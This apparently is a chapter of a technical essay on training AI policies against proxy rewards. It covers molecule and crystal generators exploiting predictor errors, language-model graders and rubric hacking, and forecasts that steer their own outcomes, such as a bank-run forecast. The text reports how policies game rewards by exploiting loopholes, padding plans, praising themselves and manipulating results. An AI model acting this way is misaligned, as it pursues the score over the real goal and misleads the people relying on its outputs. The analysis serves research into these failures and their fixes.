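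Suppose a predictor scores 1,000 untested designs in a familiar chemical family and 1,000 in an unusual one. True potency has the same average and a standard deviation of 1 in both families. The predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 in the familiar family and 3 in the unusual one. If potency and errors are independent and normally distributed, the top-scoring designs have these average values, measured from the family average:

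| Family | Predicted potency of the top design | True potency of the top design |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Unusual | 10.2 | 1.0 |

A policy that maximises the prediction will choose the unusual family, where the predictor is least reliable, and will usually get a worse compound.

### An early case in molecule design

In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues looked for this problem in programs that design drug-like molecules. They trained a classifier on half of a set of assay results and had the programs maximise the activity it predicted. They also trained two control classifiers that the programs never used, one on the same half with a different random seed and one on the other half. As the programs optimised their designs, the first classifier's scores rose above those of the controls, so part of the gain came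 from peculiarities of that one classifier.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) disputed the explanation in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*. They traced the gap to the classifiers, whose predictions already differed for molecules in the original data. With better predictors, the designed molecules scored well on the controls too. But agreement between predictors can't replace an assay, because both may have learned the same false signals.

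### The reward for a crystal generator

In *Reinforcement Learning on the Discrete Composition Channel of a Crystal Generator*, Prakash, Höllmer and colleagues (2026) describe in unusual detail how a policy exploited one substitute after another. Their policy generates crystals by choosing the chemical elements, the atoms' positions and the shape of the repeating unit. They trained it with GRPO in groups of 16 structures.

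The reward depends on predicted stability. A neural network called UMA estimates the energy of each structure after letting its atoms settle into place. The evaluator compares this energy with the convex hull, the lowest energy that known materials could reach with the same elements in the same proportions, either alone or as a mixture. A crystal above the hull could release energy by breaking down into those materials. The final reward is

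*r* = −1 + *c*(*r*_stab + *r*_new + 1) + 0.4*r*_div

- *r*_stab is minus the energy above the hull, in electronvolts (eV) per atom, with the energy limited to between 0 and 1.
- *r*_new is 1 for a structure that is new and unique in its batch, 0 for one that is neither, and in between for the rest.
- *c* falls from 1 towards 0 when a composition repeats within a group.
- *r*_div rewards structures that bring the batch's mix of compositions closer to that of known materials.

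With *c* = 1, a new and unique crystal 0.05 eV above the hull earns −1 + (−0.05 + 1 + 1), or 0.95, before the diversity bonus.

Prakash and colleagues evaluated 2,500 structures from each model on the public benchmark LeMat-GenBench. A structure succeeds if it lies within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull, differs from the model's other outputs and matches none of about 5.3 million reference structures. Training raised the success rate from 13.4% to 45.5%.

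### Five exploits

The formula is the result of several fixes. The first reward measured how little the atoms moved as they settled, and the policy learned to produce structures whose atoms hardly moved but whose energies were implausible.

Prakash and colleagues then rewarded low formation energy, which measures how strongly a compound is bound compared with its separate elements. Over 350 training iterations, the share of structures containing fluorine rose from 14% to 91%. Fluorine forms strong bonds, but a strongly bound crystal is still unstable if other compounds of the same elements are bound more strongly. The median structure ended up 1.08 eV per atom above the hull.

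Measuring energy relative to the hull takes those competitors into account. At first this reward had no upper limit, so it kept growing as the predicted energy fell further below the hull. The policy moved to a narrow family of lithium and oxygen compounds that seemed extremely stable. Their high scores came from errors in UMA and from a hull with few known competitors. Prakash and colleagues removed the incentive to go below the hull by giving every structure on or below it the same stability score.

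If few known materials define the hull, a structure can still reach it easily. With the limit in place, the policy drifted towards fluorine and oxygen compounds, until the median structure had only three reference materials near its hull. A penalty for moving away from the original model did not stop the drift.

The evaluator therefore began to abstain on structures with fewer than 12 such references, setting their advantage to zero and leaving them out of the group's average. This created the same loophole as excluding untested compounds from an average, because the policy could never lose reward on these structures. Their share rose from 19% to 58% during training, and almost all of the growth came from single-element crystals.

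For example, the policy proposed magnesium with its atoms packed in a different pattern. The benchmark counts this as a new material because its energy is close to that of ordinary magnesium and no reference structure has the same packing. Single-element structures made up 53.5% of this run's successes.

The final guard gives any structure made of a single element a stability and novelty score of −1, the worst reward. Prakash and colleagues also tried giving that penalty to all structures with too few references.

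| Model | Successes (of 2,500) | Single-element structures | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 336 | 7 | 329 |
| Abstention without the guard | 939 | 502 | 437 |
| All sparsely referenced structures penalised | 841 | 1 | 840 |
| Abstention with the single-element guard | 1,138 | 4 | 1,134 |

Judged by the benchmark alone, the unguarded run nearly tripled the number of discoveries. The number of compounds rose by only a third.

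The exploit did not depend on single-element structures being common at the start. A second model, pretrained on a database about 20 times as large, had no single-element structures among its successes in 1,000 outputs before training without the guard, and 104 afterward.

Whether a gap in the reward matters also depends on the generator. Chemeleon2, another crystal generator, has a reward that ignores the number of elements. Single-element structures still make up only 1.0% of its successes, because its design seldom produces them. When Prakash and colleagues used that reward to train their own generator, the share was 7.5%, or 4.1% if they let the atoms settle before scoring.

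### How much of the crystal gain is real

The reward and the benchmark both count novelty and uniqueness, so some improvement on the benchmark was to be expected. Without the novelty and uniqueness term, training still raised the success rate to 39.3%, achieving about 80% of the full gain. The benchmark's novelty test is also harder than the reward's because it uses far more reference structures.

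This comparison does not address the overlap in how the reward and the benchmark measure stability. UMA supplies the energies for the reward and is also one of the benchmark's three predictors, at least two of which must agree. The reward and the benchmark also use hulls built from the same reference data, so a material missing from that data can inflate both scores.

Prakash and colleagues checked UMA's results against density functional theory (DFT), a slower quantum-mechanical calculation that played no part in the reward. For 63 of the 67 structures with enough references, DFT and UMA agreed on whether the structure was within 0.1 eV of the hull. For the final model, they agreed on 20 of 22. In one of those 20 cases, both placed a cobalt–holmium compound outside the threshold, but UMA put it just outside, at 0.101 eV, while DFT put it at 0.283 eV.

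DFT and UMA also agreed on 19 of 21 structures with too few references, but the DFT hull lacks the same competing materials. The agreement therefore supports the predicted energies but doesn't show that the structures are stable. Structures with too few references make up 23.5% of the final model's successes. Leaving them out reduces its success rate to about 35%, compared with about 10.5% for the original model, so most of the improvement remains.

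The benchmark also reports how many new and unique structures are fully stable, not just nearly stable. That number did not improve with training; it was 8 before and 7 afterwards. The reward formula may explain this, because moving a crystal from 0.1 eV above the hull down to the hull adds only 0.1 to the reward, while being new and unique can add 1. The share of outputs that passed basic structural checks also fell, from 94.1% to 69.8%.

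### Predicting the results of AI experiments

A research world model predicts an experiment's result from its description and the results of earlier experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can do this for AI research. They collected 2,653 results from nine settings, including pretraining, later training and the speed of finished models. The experiments had taken about 172,000 hours on H100 chips.

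A language model predicted how much each proposed change, such as a different learning rate, would improve the result. The correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the changes averaged 0.51 across five settings without past results and 0.77 with past results from the same setting. Past results from other settings helped less, raising the average from 0.63 to 0.73 in a separate test on five pretraining settings.

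Past results can also mislead. Several of the models had improved after switching to Muon, a training algorithm, so a simple predictor based on similar past experiments forecast a gain from a Muon variant on a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. The language model predicted the loss almost exactly without any past results.

Wang and colleagues used the predictions to choose among proposed experiments. When the model chose three of 16 experiments, past results from the same setting reduced the average loss from missing the best one by 58%. Choosing from a fixed list requires less accuracy from a predictor than training a policy on its predictions, because training can push the policy toward proposals that the predictor overrates.

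### Predicted gains as a reward

In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a research world model as the reward. Their policy proposes changes to the design or training of a small language model. A proposal's true gain is how much it reduces the small model's prediction error compared with a reference version, and measuring it requires a full training run. Each run takes about 45 GPU-hours, so measuring the 25,600 proposals in a modest course of reinforcement learning would take about 1.15 million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million.

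They instead gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol 100 measured results and had it predict the gain from each new proposal. For a valid proposal, the main part of the reward is

*r* = clip(*ĝ*/τ, −6, 6)

where *ĝ* is the predicted gain and τ adjusts for the typical size of gains on that task. The clip limits the reward from any single wild prediction. A small bonus favours types of change that are rare in the group. Proposals that repeat an earlier one rank below all valid new ones, and proposals that cannot be implemented get −6.

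A policy could otherwise earn a high predicted gain each time it repeated a proposal, like the policy that keeps naming the same active compound. Lin and colleagues' training algorithm, like the modified GRPO described earlier, does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

With only the original 100 results, the predictor became less accurate than chance as the policy changed. Lin and colleagues tested this by carrying out proposals on held-out tasks. Early in training, the predictor correctly ranked 72% of pairs of proposals, but by step 128 it ranked only 37% correctly. In that run, the policy had shifted toward proposals that the predictor overestimated.

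For example, the predictor predicted a gain of between 0.7 and 1.25 reward units from one change to Nanochat's training, but the measured result was −1.46. The change's share of the policy's proposals for Nanochat still rose from 30% to 79% by step 64.

In the main version of the method, Lin and colleagues paused training three times, carried out some of the proposals that the predictor rated highest, and updated the predictor with the results. This took about 100 additional training runs. The share of proposals with the bad Nanochat change fell to 8%. In the longer analysis, which included a fourth update, the predictor ranked at least 61% of pairs correctly throughout training.

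Measuring the most highly rated proposals makes sense because training is about to reinforce them. When Lin and colleagues measured randomly chosen proposals instead, the policy's average real gain was 10.8 thousandths of a bit per byte of text, compared with 17.1 for the most highly rated ones. But a predictor that received 100 additional results at the start and no updates led to a gain of 14.8, more than random updates did. Lin and colleagues suggest that random updates may add misleading examples. Chance differences between training runs could also explain part of the gap.

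The trained policy's proposals produced real gains. The table shows results on held-out tasks for ordinary language models, which write one token at a time.

| Policy | Average real gain (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Proposals that made the model worse |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | −7.9 | 70.4% |
| GPT-6 Sol without past results | 6.5 | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol with 300 past results | 6.2 | 29.6% |
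| After training | 17.1 | 39.2% |

These figures come from measured training runs, so they are stronger evidence than a high predicted reward. They concern single proposals and do not show whether the policy could direct a long research project.

The policy reads a history of earlier proposals and their results before making a new one. Because measured results are scarce, Lin and colleagues add predicted gains to these histories during training. If the predictor overestimates the gain from a change, the same error can affect both the reward and the evidence that the policy reads.

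### Rubrics taken from published papers

Some proposals are too varied for a numerical predictor to score. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write research plans. Another language model extracted research goals from published papers, each with a rubric listing the features a good plan should have. After filtering, each rubric had ten items. The machine learning dataset contained 6,872 training goals, each from a different paper.

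The policy sees only the goal. A frozen copy of the original model grades the plan with access to the rubric and a reference solution. For each rubric item, it looks for violations of seven general guidelines, such as vague proposals or excessive cost, and the item counts only if it finds none. The reward is

(rubric items satisfied / all rubric items) − (1 if the plan breaks the format rules, otherwise 0)

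A plan that satisfies seven of ten items earns 0.7, or −0.3 if it exceeds 750 words. Goel and colleagues added the limit because the policy had started writing much longer plans, which have more chances to satisfy an item and tend to score higher with language model graders.

The private rubric records what one group of researchers considered important, so a good plan that takes another approach could lose reward. In one example, the goal is to improve the instructions language models receive for using software tools. The rubric requires a trial-and-error method modelled on how people learn to use tools, but this requirement is not in the goal.

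Goel and colleagues tested the plans with 25 machine learning experts, who spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70.0% of comparisons. Its plans scored 7.89 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan.

The trained model did worse on two practical questions. Experts found its plan clearer to carry out in 43.7% of comparisons and more feasible in 36.4%. They expected it to lead to better research results in 73.4%, but nobody carried out the plans to test this.

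The grader also became less reliable during training. Its scores kept rising, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from those of Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger language model whose scores were not used as rewards. Claude's ratings of the plans' cost and effort efficiency also fell, while the frozen grader's rose. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues think may have inflated the frozen grader's scores. They used the model from step 100 for their main results.

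An additional grader can also be wrong. A panel of Claude and two other leading models agreed only modestly with the experts on individual pairs of plans (Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But here the experts' doubts about feasibility support Claude's judgement that the plans had become too elaborate.

### Reproducing rubric hacking with planted biases

It is hard to tell from a rising rubric score how much of the gain is real. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made the two parts visible by adding a known bias to the reward:

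reward = ordinary rubric score + 0.5*b*

where *b* is 1 if a second grader finds a particular feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The feature was a specific word, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. An answer with a rubric score of 0.4 that praises itself earns 0.9, more than an answer that scores 0.8 without self-praise.

A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on instruction-following and health questions with one bias at a time, exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations. In these runs, the total reward kept rising while the ordinary rubric score stalled or fell.

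The exploitation began as early as step 68 and as late as step 478. It started sooner when good answers already tended to contain the feature, because training then reinforced both together. On instruction-following tasks, for example, the favoured word was at first about as common in good answers as in bad ones, and the policy began to exploit it at step 116. Self-praise was less common in good answers, and the policy began to exploit it at step 478.

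This could help explain the unnecessary detail in the research plans. Specific plans are usually better than vague ones, so a policy that learns to write better plans will also learn to add detail, and may keep adding it after it stops being useful. The planted-bias experiment didn't test research plans, so this remains a conjecture.

The damage was sometimes large. On a health benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training, 47.4 after training without the added bias, and only 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise. With the bonus for a specific word, it scored 44.4, which is higher than before training, so the policy can exploit a bias and still learn something useful.

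Because the researchers planted the biases, the results don't show how common or strong such biases are in ordinary graders. The unbiased score also comes from a language model, which may have biases of its own.

### What real measurements would reveal

The substitutes leave different errors for a policy to exploit, and the tests that could expose them differ greatly in cost.

| Source of the reward | What a policy can exploit | What a real test would reveal |
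|---|---|---|
| Activity predictor | Errors about unfamiliar molecules | Whether the molecule is active in the assay |
| Predicted energy and known materials | Energy errors, missing competitors and a loose definition of novelty | Whether anyone can make the crystal and how long it lasts |
| Research world model | Changes whose gains it overestimates | The actual gain, after a full training run |
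| Grader with a private rubric | The grader's preferences, such as length or detail | Whether the plan answers the research question, perhaps after years of work |

The research world model is the easiest to correct because each test is practical to run and measures the quantity the model predicted. A research plan is much harder to evaluate. Its result depends on luck and on whether the hypothesis is true, as well as on the plan's quality, so carrying out one plan once would provide little evidence of the grader's accuracy.

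Better measurement also can't fix a reward for the wrong thing. The lithium and oxygen compounds depended on false predictions, which better calculations or experiments could expose, but the rearranged metals did not. Prakash and colleagues checked seven single-element structures with DFT, and six remained within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull. Even if a laboratory confirmed those energies, the chemists would have only new arrangements of elements they already knew.

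## When the output can change the result

The assay results for the 1,000 compounds were on file before the policy saw any description, and a forecast can't change whether a compound is active. Resolved questions and old hospital files also have fixed results. But an evaluator can also ask a question first and record the result later, and the policy's output may then help cause that result.

The reward ceiling derived earlier assumed that the record had the same probabilities, P(*z* | *x*), whatever the policy wrote. If the output affects the record, these become P(*z* | *x*, *y*), and the best expected reward is

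max_y Σ_z P(*z* | *x*, *y*) S(*y*, *z*)

A policy can now gain reward by making the result easier to predict, so a score above the old ceiling is no longer good evidence of a leak.

### FutureWorld

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on questions that are still open. Each evening, the system collects about 2,000 candidate questions from 72 websites and keeps 500, all due to resolve the next day. The model searches the web and states a probability for each. A day later, the system looks up the results, computes the negative Brier score for each stored forecast and updates the model with GRPO. Nobody knows the results when the model makes its forecasts, so it can't recall them or find them online.

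On average, the system could not retrieve a result for 36% of the questions at the scheduled time, and it discarded those questions. Some were about events that had been postponed or cancelled. If the answer to these would otherwise have counted as "no", discarding them teaches the policy to overestimate how often planned events go ahead.

Han and colleagues trained three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters for eight days, then had the original models and every daily version answer the same 500 questions on the same day. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved with training. But the models could read prediction markets during their searches, so some of the gain may come from learning to look up the odds.

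A forecast could affect the outcome of some questions but not others. One training question is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F, which no forecast can change. A separate benchmark includes questions about the price of hogs in China and the words Google will use in its next earnings call. The hog price could move if traders followed the forecasts, and an executive who read the forecast could choose or avoid a word. During training, though, the system only stores the forecasts, so they can't affect any of these outcomes unless somebody publishes them or acts on them.

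### Forecasts that change their own accuracy

Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction in 2020, according to *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022). A prediction problem is performative if making the prediction influences the distribution of the data being predicted. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives real examples, including the property company Zillow's house price estimates, which affect sale prices, and predictions of illness severity, which affect treatment.

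For a yes-or-no event, let *f*(*p*) be the event's probability after the forecaster states *p*. The forecast is accurate if *f*(*p*) = *p*, meaning that *p* is a fixed point of *f*. A forecast is self-fulfilling if stating it makes it correct, and self-defeating if stating it makes it wrong.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought this influence invalidated published economic forecasts, as *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon replied in 1954 that an accurate forecast exists if *f* is continuous. Since *f*(0) is at least 0 and *f*(1) is at most 1, a continuous *f* must satisfy *f*(*p*) = *p* for some *p*.

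There may be no accurate forecast if the probability of the outcome does not change continuously with the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, imagine a government that imposes social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. If distancing always prevents the cases and they always occur without it, any forecast above one half is too high and any other forecast is too low.

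### Why the Brier score rewards an inaccurate forecast

Suppose chemists read the policy's forecast before testing a new compound, and test it at more doses if the forecast is high. More doses give more chances to detect activity, so stating *p* makes the probability that they record the compound as active

*f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.5*p*

The only accurate forecast is 0.2, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.2. The expected Brier loss is still the squared inaccuracy plus the variance of the result:

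(*p* − *f*(*p*))² + *f*(*p*)(1 − *f*(*p*)) = 0.1 + 0.3*p*

| Forecast | Probability of an active result | Squared inaccuracy | Variance | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that the variance is fixed, but here the policy can reduce it by discouraging thorough tests. Stating a probability of 0 when the true probability of activity is one in ten adds 0.01 to the penalty for inaccuracy but reduces the variance by 0.07, so the policy gets a higher reward for calling activity impossible. The chemists also miss active compounds that they would have found with more tests.

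*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a newspaper's AI that forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run seems likely. In the paper's formula for how the forecast affects the probability of a run, forecasts of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are all accurate. Under the Brier score, however, the AI earns the highest expected reward by forecasting 1, which makes the run 94.6% likely. The expected loss is then 0.054, compared with 0.09 for the accurate forecast of 0.1.

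Accuracy alone wouldn't protect the bank, since 0.9 is accurate too. Perdomo's *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, in a statistical sense, but often undesirable.

### What a better scoring rule can achieve

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases in which an accurate forecast exists but another forecast scores better. If one draws *f* at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate, leaving aside forecasts of 0 or 1.

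The size of the error depends on the forecaster's influence. Under the Brier score, the best forecast satisfies

|*p* − *f*(*p*)| ≤ *L* |*p* − ½|

where *L* is the largest rate at which the forecast can move the event's probability. In the compound example *L* is 0.5, so the error at *p* = 0 could be as large as 0.25, though it is actually 0.1. With the same accurate forecast of 0.2 but an *L* of only 0.1, the best forecast is about 0.16, and the event's probability is then about 0.20. Influence therefore matters little if few people act on the forecast.

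Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. The straight-line distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities, each a list of five numbers, averaged 0.10. They chose the influence functions for convenience, so the average doesn't show how large the errors would be in real markets or elections.

With two outcomes, designers who know a limit on *L* can make the error as small as they like. For the compound example, they could use the score

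e^(50*p*)(1.02 − *p*) if the compound is active, and e^(50*p*)(0.02 − *p*) if it is not.

This rule is proper for fixed events. In this case, where the forecast can change the result, the best forecast is 0.22, which makes the probability 0.21, so the error is only one percentage point. But the penalty for a small misreport is about 4,000 times as large when the true probability is two thirds as when it is one half. A model trained with this score might learn little about events with probabilities near one half or below. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a small error has stakes that vary exponentially.

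The rule also favours some accurate forecasts over others. In the bank example, it would favour a forecast near 0.9, which is nearly accurate but causes a run in most cases. A mirror-image rule would favour the one near 0.1, so the designers have to know which result they want. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model that includes audits.

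### Whether training would reinforce influence

A reward can favour forecasts that change the result even if training never teaches a model to make them. If developers train only on questions that have already resolved, no forecast gets a higher reward by changing a result, so no update directly reinforces doing so.

When forecasts can change the results of live questions, the forecast that training produces depends on the algorithm. Suppose a developer repeatedly records the results that follow a forecast and uses their frequency as the next forecast. In the compound example, a forecast of 0.6 leads to 0.4, then 0.3, then 0.25, approaching 0.2. The developer treats the results as fixed at each step, so the process settles at 0.2, the forecast that matches the frequency it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a forecast performatively stable. They call a forecast performatively optimal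 if it minimises the expected loss once its own influence on the results is included.

Gradient descent on the error between a stated number and the recorded result behaves the same way. On average, it moves *p* in proportion to *f*(*p*) − *p*, which is zero at 0.2. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a policy gradient, such as the basic update reward × ∇ log π, differs because it also reinforces forecasts that earned more by changing the result. In the example, it follows the slope of 0.1 + 0.3*p* down to *p* = 0.

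GRPO is also a policy gradient method, but it compares forecasts scored against the same result. Suppose a group contains the forecasts 0 and 0.2, and the chemists respond to the average, 0.1. The probability of an active result is then 0.15, so the expected loss is 0.15 for the forecast of 0 and 0.13 for the forecast of 0.2. The lower forecast makes an inactive result more likely, but this reduces the expected loss of both forecasts. GRPO without division by the standard deviation would therefore favour 0.2, and it would settle at the accurate forecast if the forecasts in each group were spread evenly around their average.

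The division changes this because the forecast of 0 scores better whenever the result is inactive, which happens 85% of the time. The bias described earlier therefore moves training towards 0, even though the algorithm gives no credit for influence. A developer who saw only the final forecast could not tell whether it came from this bias or from credit for influence.

Han and colleagues score four forecasts per question against the same result, so their training would give a forecast little credit for influencing that result, even if they published the forecasts. Training that used one forecast per question and compared its reward with an estimate made beforehand would give full credit for that influence.

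### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish incentives present in the reward from incentives revealed to the learner. An incentive is present if some behaviour would increase the reward. It is revealed if the training algorithm would teach that behaviour, given enough capacity and experience; otherwise it is hidden.

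In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduces the immediate reward by half a point and adds one point to the next round's reward. The designers want the learner to consider only the immediate reward, so it should defect. A simple policy gradient method almost always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. The reward formula had not changed, but selection favoured learners that had improved their own future conditions. Q-learning led to cooperation in three of five runs even without this selection. It learned mainly from rounds in which the learner had repeated its previous choice, so it credited cooperation with points earned by cooperating the round before.

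The simple policy gradient succeeded in this test because it ignored the next round's reward, which was the only reward that influence could affect. A forecast can affect the result used to score that same forecast, so the test doesn't show that the algorithm would also succeed with forecasts.

Krueger and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's investment benefited another. This did not work well in their simulation of news recommendation, where population-based training improved accuracy but also changed users' interests faster. They assumed in the simulation that recommendations change interests, so the results show how selection can increase this effect but not how large it is on real websites.

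The same risk arises if a developer publishes forecasts from several versions of a model on different questions and keeps the version with the best score. Testing all versions on the same questions would remove much of the benefit of influencing outcomes, for the same reason that this benefit largely cancels within a GRPO group.

### The counterfactual oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes designing the reward so that an oracle, an AI system that can only answer questions, has no incentive to change the result through its answer. The paper's counterfactual oracle earns reward only when nobody reads its answer.

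The oracle gives its answer, and a random process then decides whether to hide it. In most cases, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of 0 and people read the answer. Occasionally there is an erasure event: the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the result and scores the answer automatically. The reward is

*R* = *I* × S(answer, result)

where *I* is 1 in an erasure event and 0 otherwise. An answer that people read can't earn anything, and a hidden answer can't influence them. With a proper scoring rule, the best answer is therefore an honest forecast of what would happen if nobody read it.

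That forecast may be wrong once people read it. Suppose the compound in the earlier example would have a 0.3 probability of an active result if the chemists saw no forecast. The oracle outputs 0.3, the chemists respond to it, and the probability becomes 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.25.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have made 6 and the network forecast 6, the company made 7.8 once people read the forecast. An accurate public forecast would have been 10.5, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error on unread forecasts fell to zero, but its error on the forecasts people read did not. Even a perfect prediction of what a company would make if nobody read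 the forecast would be too low by 30% of that amount when people did read it.

When a prediction is meant as a warning, the counterfactual answer may be more useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that turn out false because somebody acted on them. For example, a government planning for an epidemic would want to know what would happen if it did nothing.

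The design has several requirements:

- The automatic scorer must resist manipulation, and the question must be specific enough for it to score.
- The oracle must not be able to tell in advance whether people will read its answer. If it knew they would, every answer would earn 0 and it would have no reason to give a useful one.
- After an erasure, nobody may put the same question to a second oracle and read that answer, because the first oracle's best forecast would then depend on the second one's influence.
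- Somebody must still produce the result. To score an answer about whether a treatment works, doctors have to try the treatment without having read the answer.

Learning is also slow. If the system erases 1% of answers, the other 99% of questions provide no reward, and people have to do without the erased answers. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant that erases answers only inside the system's planning model. This avoids withholding real answers, but the model must correctly predict what people would do without them.

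FutureWorld's training resembles a counterfactual oracle whose answers are all erased, as long as nobody acts on the stored forecasts. Every resolved question provides a training signal, but the forecasts may become less accurate once people start using the model.

### Forecasts for each possible action

Boeken and colleagues suggest asking for a separate forecast for each possible action. In the Covid-19 example, the policy would forecast many cases without distancing and few with it. These conditional forecasts can be accurate whatever the government decides, provided that they affect cases only through the choice of action and that nothing else influences both that choice and the cases.

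Ordinary proper scoring rules don't guarantee honest forecasts when people use the forecasts to choose an action, because the evaluator can score only the forecast for the action they take. Suppose treatment A works for 50% of patients and treatment B for 10%, and a hospital uses the treatment with the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to choose A, with an expected Brier loss of 0.25. A policy can lower its expected loss to 0.09 by forecasting 0% for A and 10% for B, which leads the hospital to choose B. The hospital then never tries A, so the evaluator has no result to show that the forecast for A was false.

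The hospital could sometimes choose treatments at random and give more weight to results from rarely chosen treatments, as in importance sampling, but some patients would then receive the treatment with the worse forecast. Boeken and colleagues also consider estimating the forecast's inaccuracy directly, without the variance that the policy can manipulate. If two independent results *y*₁ and *y*₂ follow the same forecast, the expected value of (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂) is (*p* − *f*(*p*))², which is lowest when the forecast is accurate. This method doesn't work for an election or a bank run, which happens only once and so can't provide a second result.

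Another of their solutions is to reward the policy for how well the decision turns out and add a suitably scaled proper score for the forecast. If the hospital values a successful treatment at 1, the honest forecasts earn an average of 0.5 from the decision and the false ones earn 0.1. This gives the policy a reason to recommend the better treatment, but the designers must specify what counts as a good result. If they count only survival to discharge, the policy can gain by steering the hospital towards treatments that keep patients alive until discharge but not much longer.

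## What the policy learns from hidden outcomes

If the results stay hidden, the scoring rule is proper and the forecasts can't affect the events, the policy can raise its average reward only by forecasting better. But different forecasting methods can produce equally good forecasts in training, and we can't tell from the reward which one the policy has learned.

### Credit from lucky outcomes

A single outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning behind a forecast. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.6. One output forecasts 0.6 from sound reasoning, while another forecasts 0.7 from a misreading of a news article. If the event happens, their Brier losses are 0.16 and 0.09, so training favours the flawed output. If it doesn't, the losses are 0.36 and 0.49, and training favours the sound one. The flawed output therefore has the lower loss 60% of the time, even though its expected loss is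 0.01 higher.

Training reinforces the reasoning along with the forecast. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) applies each update to every token (word or word fragment) of the output, so when a forecast based on a misreading happens to be right, the update makes the misreading more likely too. GRPO compares outputs within a group, but this doesn't remove the luck, because all of them are scored against the same result.

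A sound forecast of an unlikely event can lose to a reckless one by a wide margin. If an event with a probability of 0.2 happens, an honest forecast of 0.2 has a loss of 0.64 and a reckless forecast of 0.9 has a loss of 0.01. The reckless forecast has a much higher expected loss, 0.65 compared with 0.16, but it has the lower loss on one such question in five.

Chandak and colleagues give lucky guesses as one reason to train on questions without a fixed list of answers. Bad reasoning still gets a yes-or-no question right about half the time. If good reasoning is right 70% of the time, a correct answer is only 1.4 times as likely after good reasoning as after bad. On an open-ended question, bad reasoning might be right 5% of the time and good reasoning 40%, so a correct answer would be eight times as likely after good reasoning.

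### What averaging can and cannot remove

Luck matters less if the policy answers many independent questions. Suppose the policy forecasts 0.7 for many events that each have a probability of 0.6. Its total loss is lower than that of honest forecasts of 0.6 only if more than 65% of the events happen. The chance of this is about 13% with 100 independent events and 2% with 400.

Questions from the same period are rarely independent. A recession, for example, affects questions about jobs, share prices and elections together. Suppose the share of events that happen varies between periods around an average of 60%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. In about 16% of periods, the underlying rate will be above 65%, and the mistaken forecasts will score better however many questions the developer adds from that period. 10,000 questions from one period estimate the long-run rate only about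 as precisely as 95 independent ones.

A policy can also gain by learning the dataset's base rate. If its forecasts average 0.50 but only 35% of the events happen, subtracting 0.15 from every forecast improves the Brier score by 0.15², or 0.0225, but the policy is no better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. If the base rate is 60% in the next period, the same adjustment makes the score 0.0525 worse.

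### Levy's coin-flip experiment

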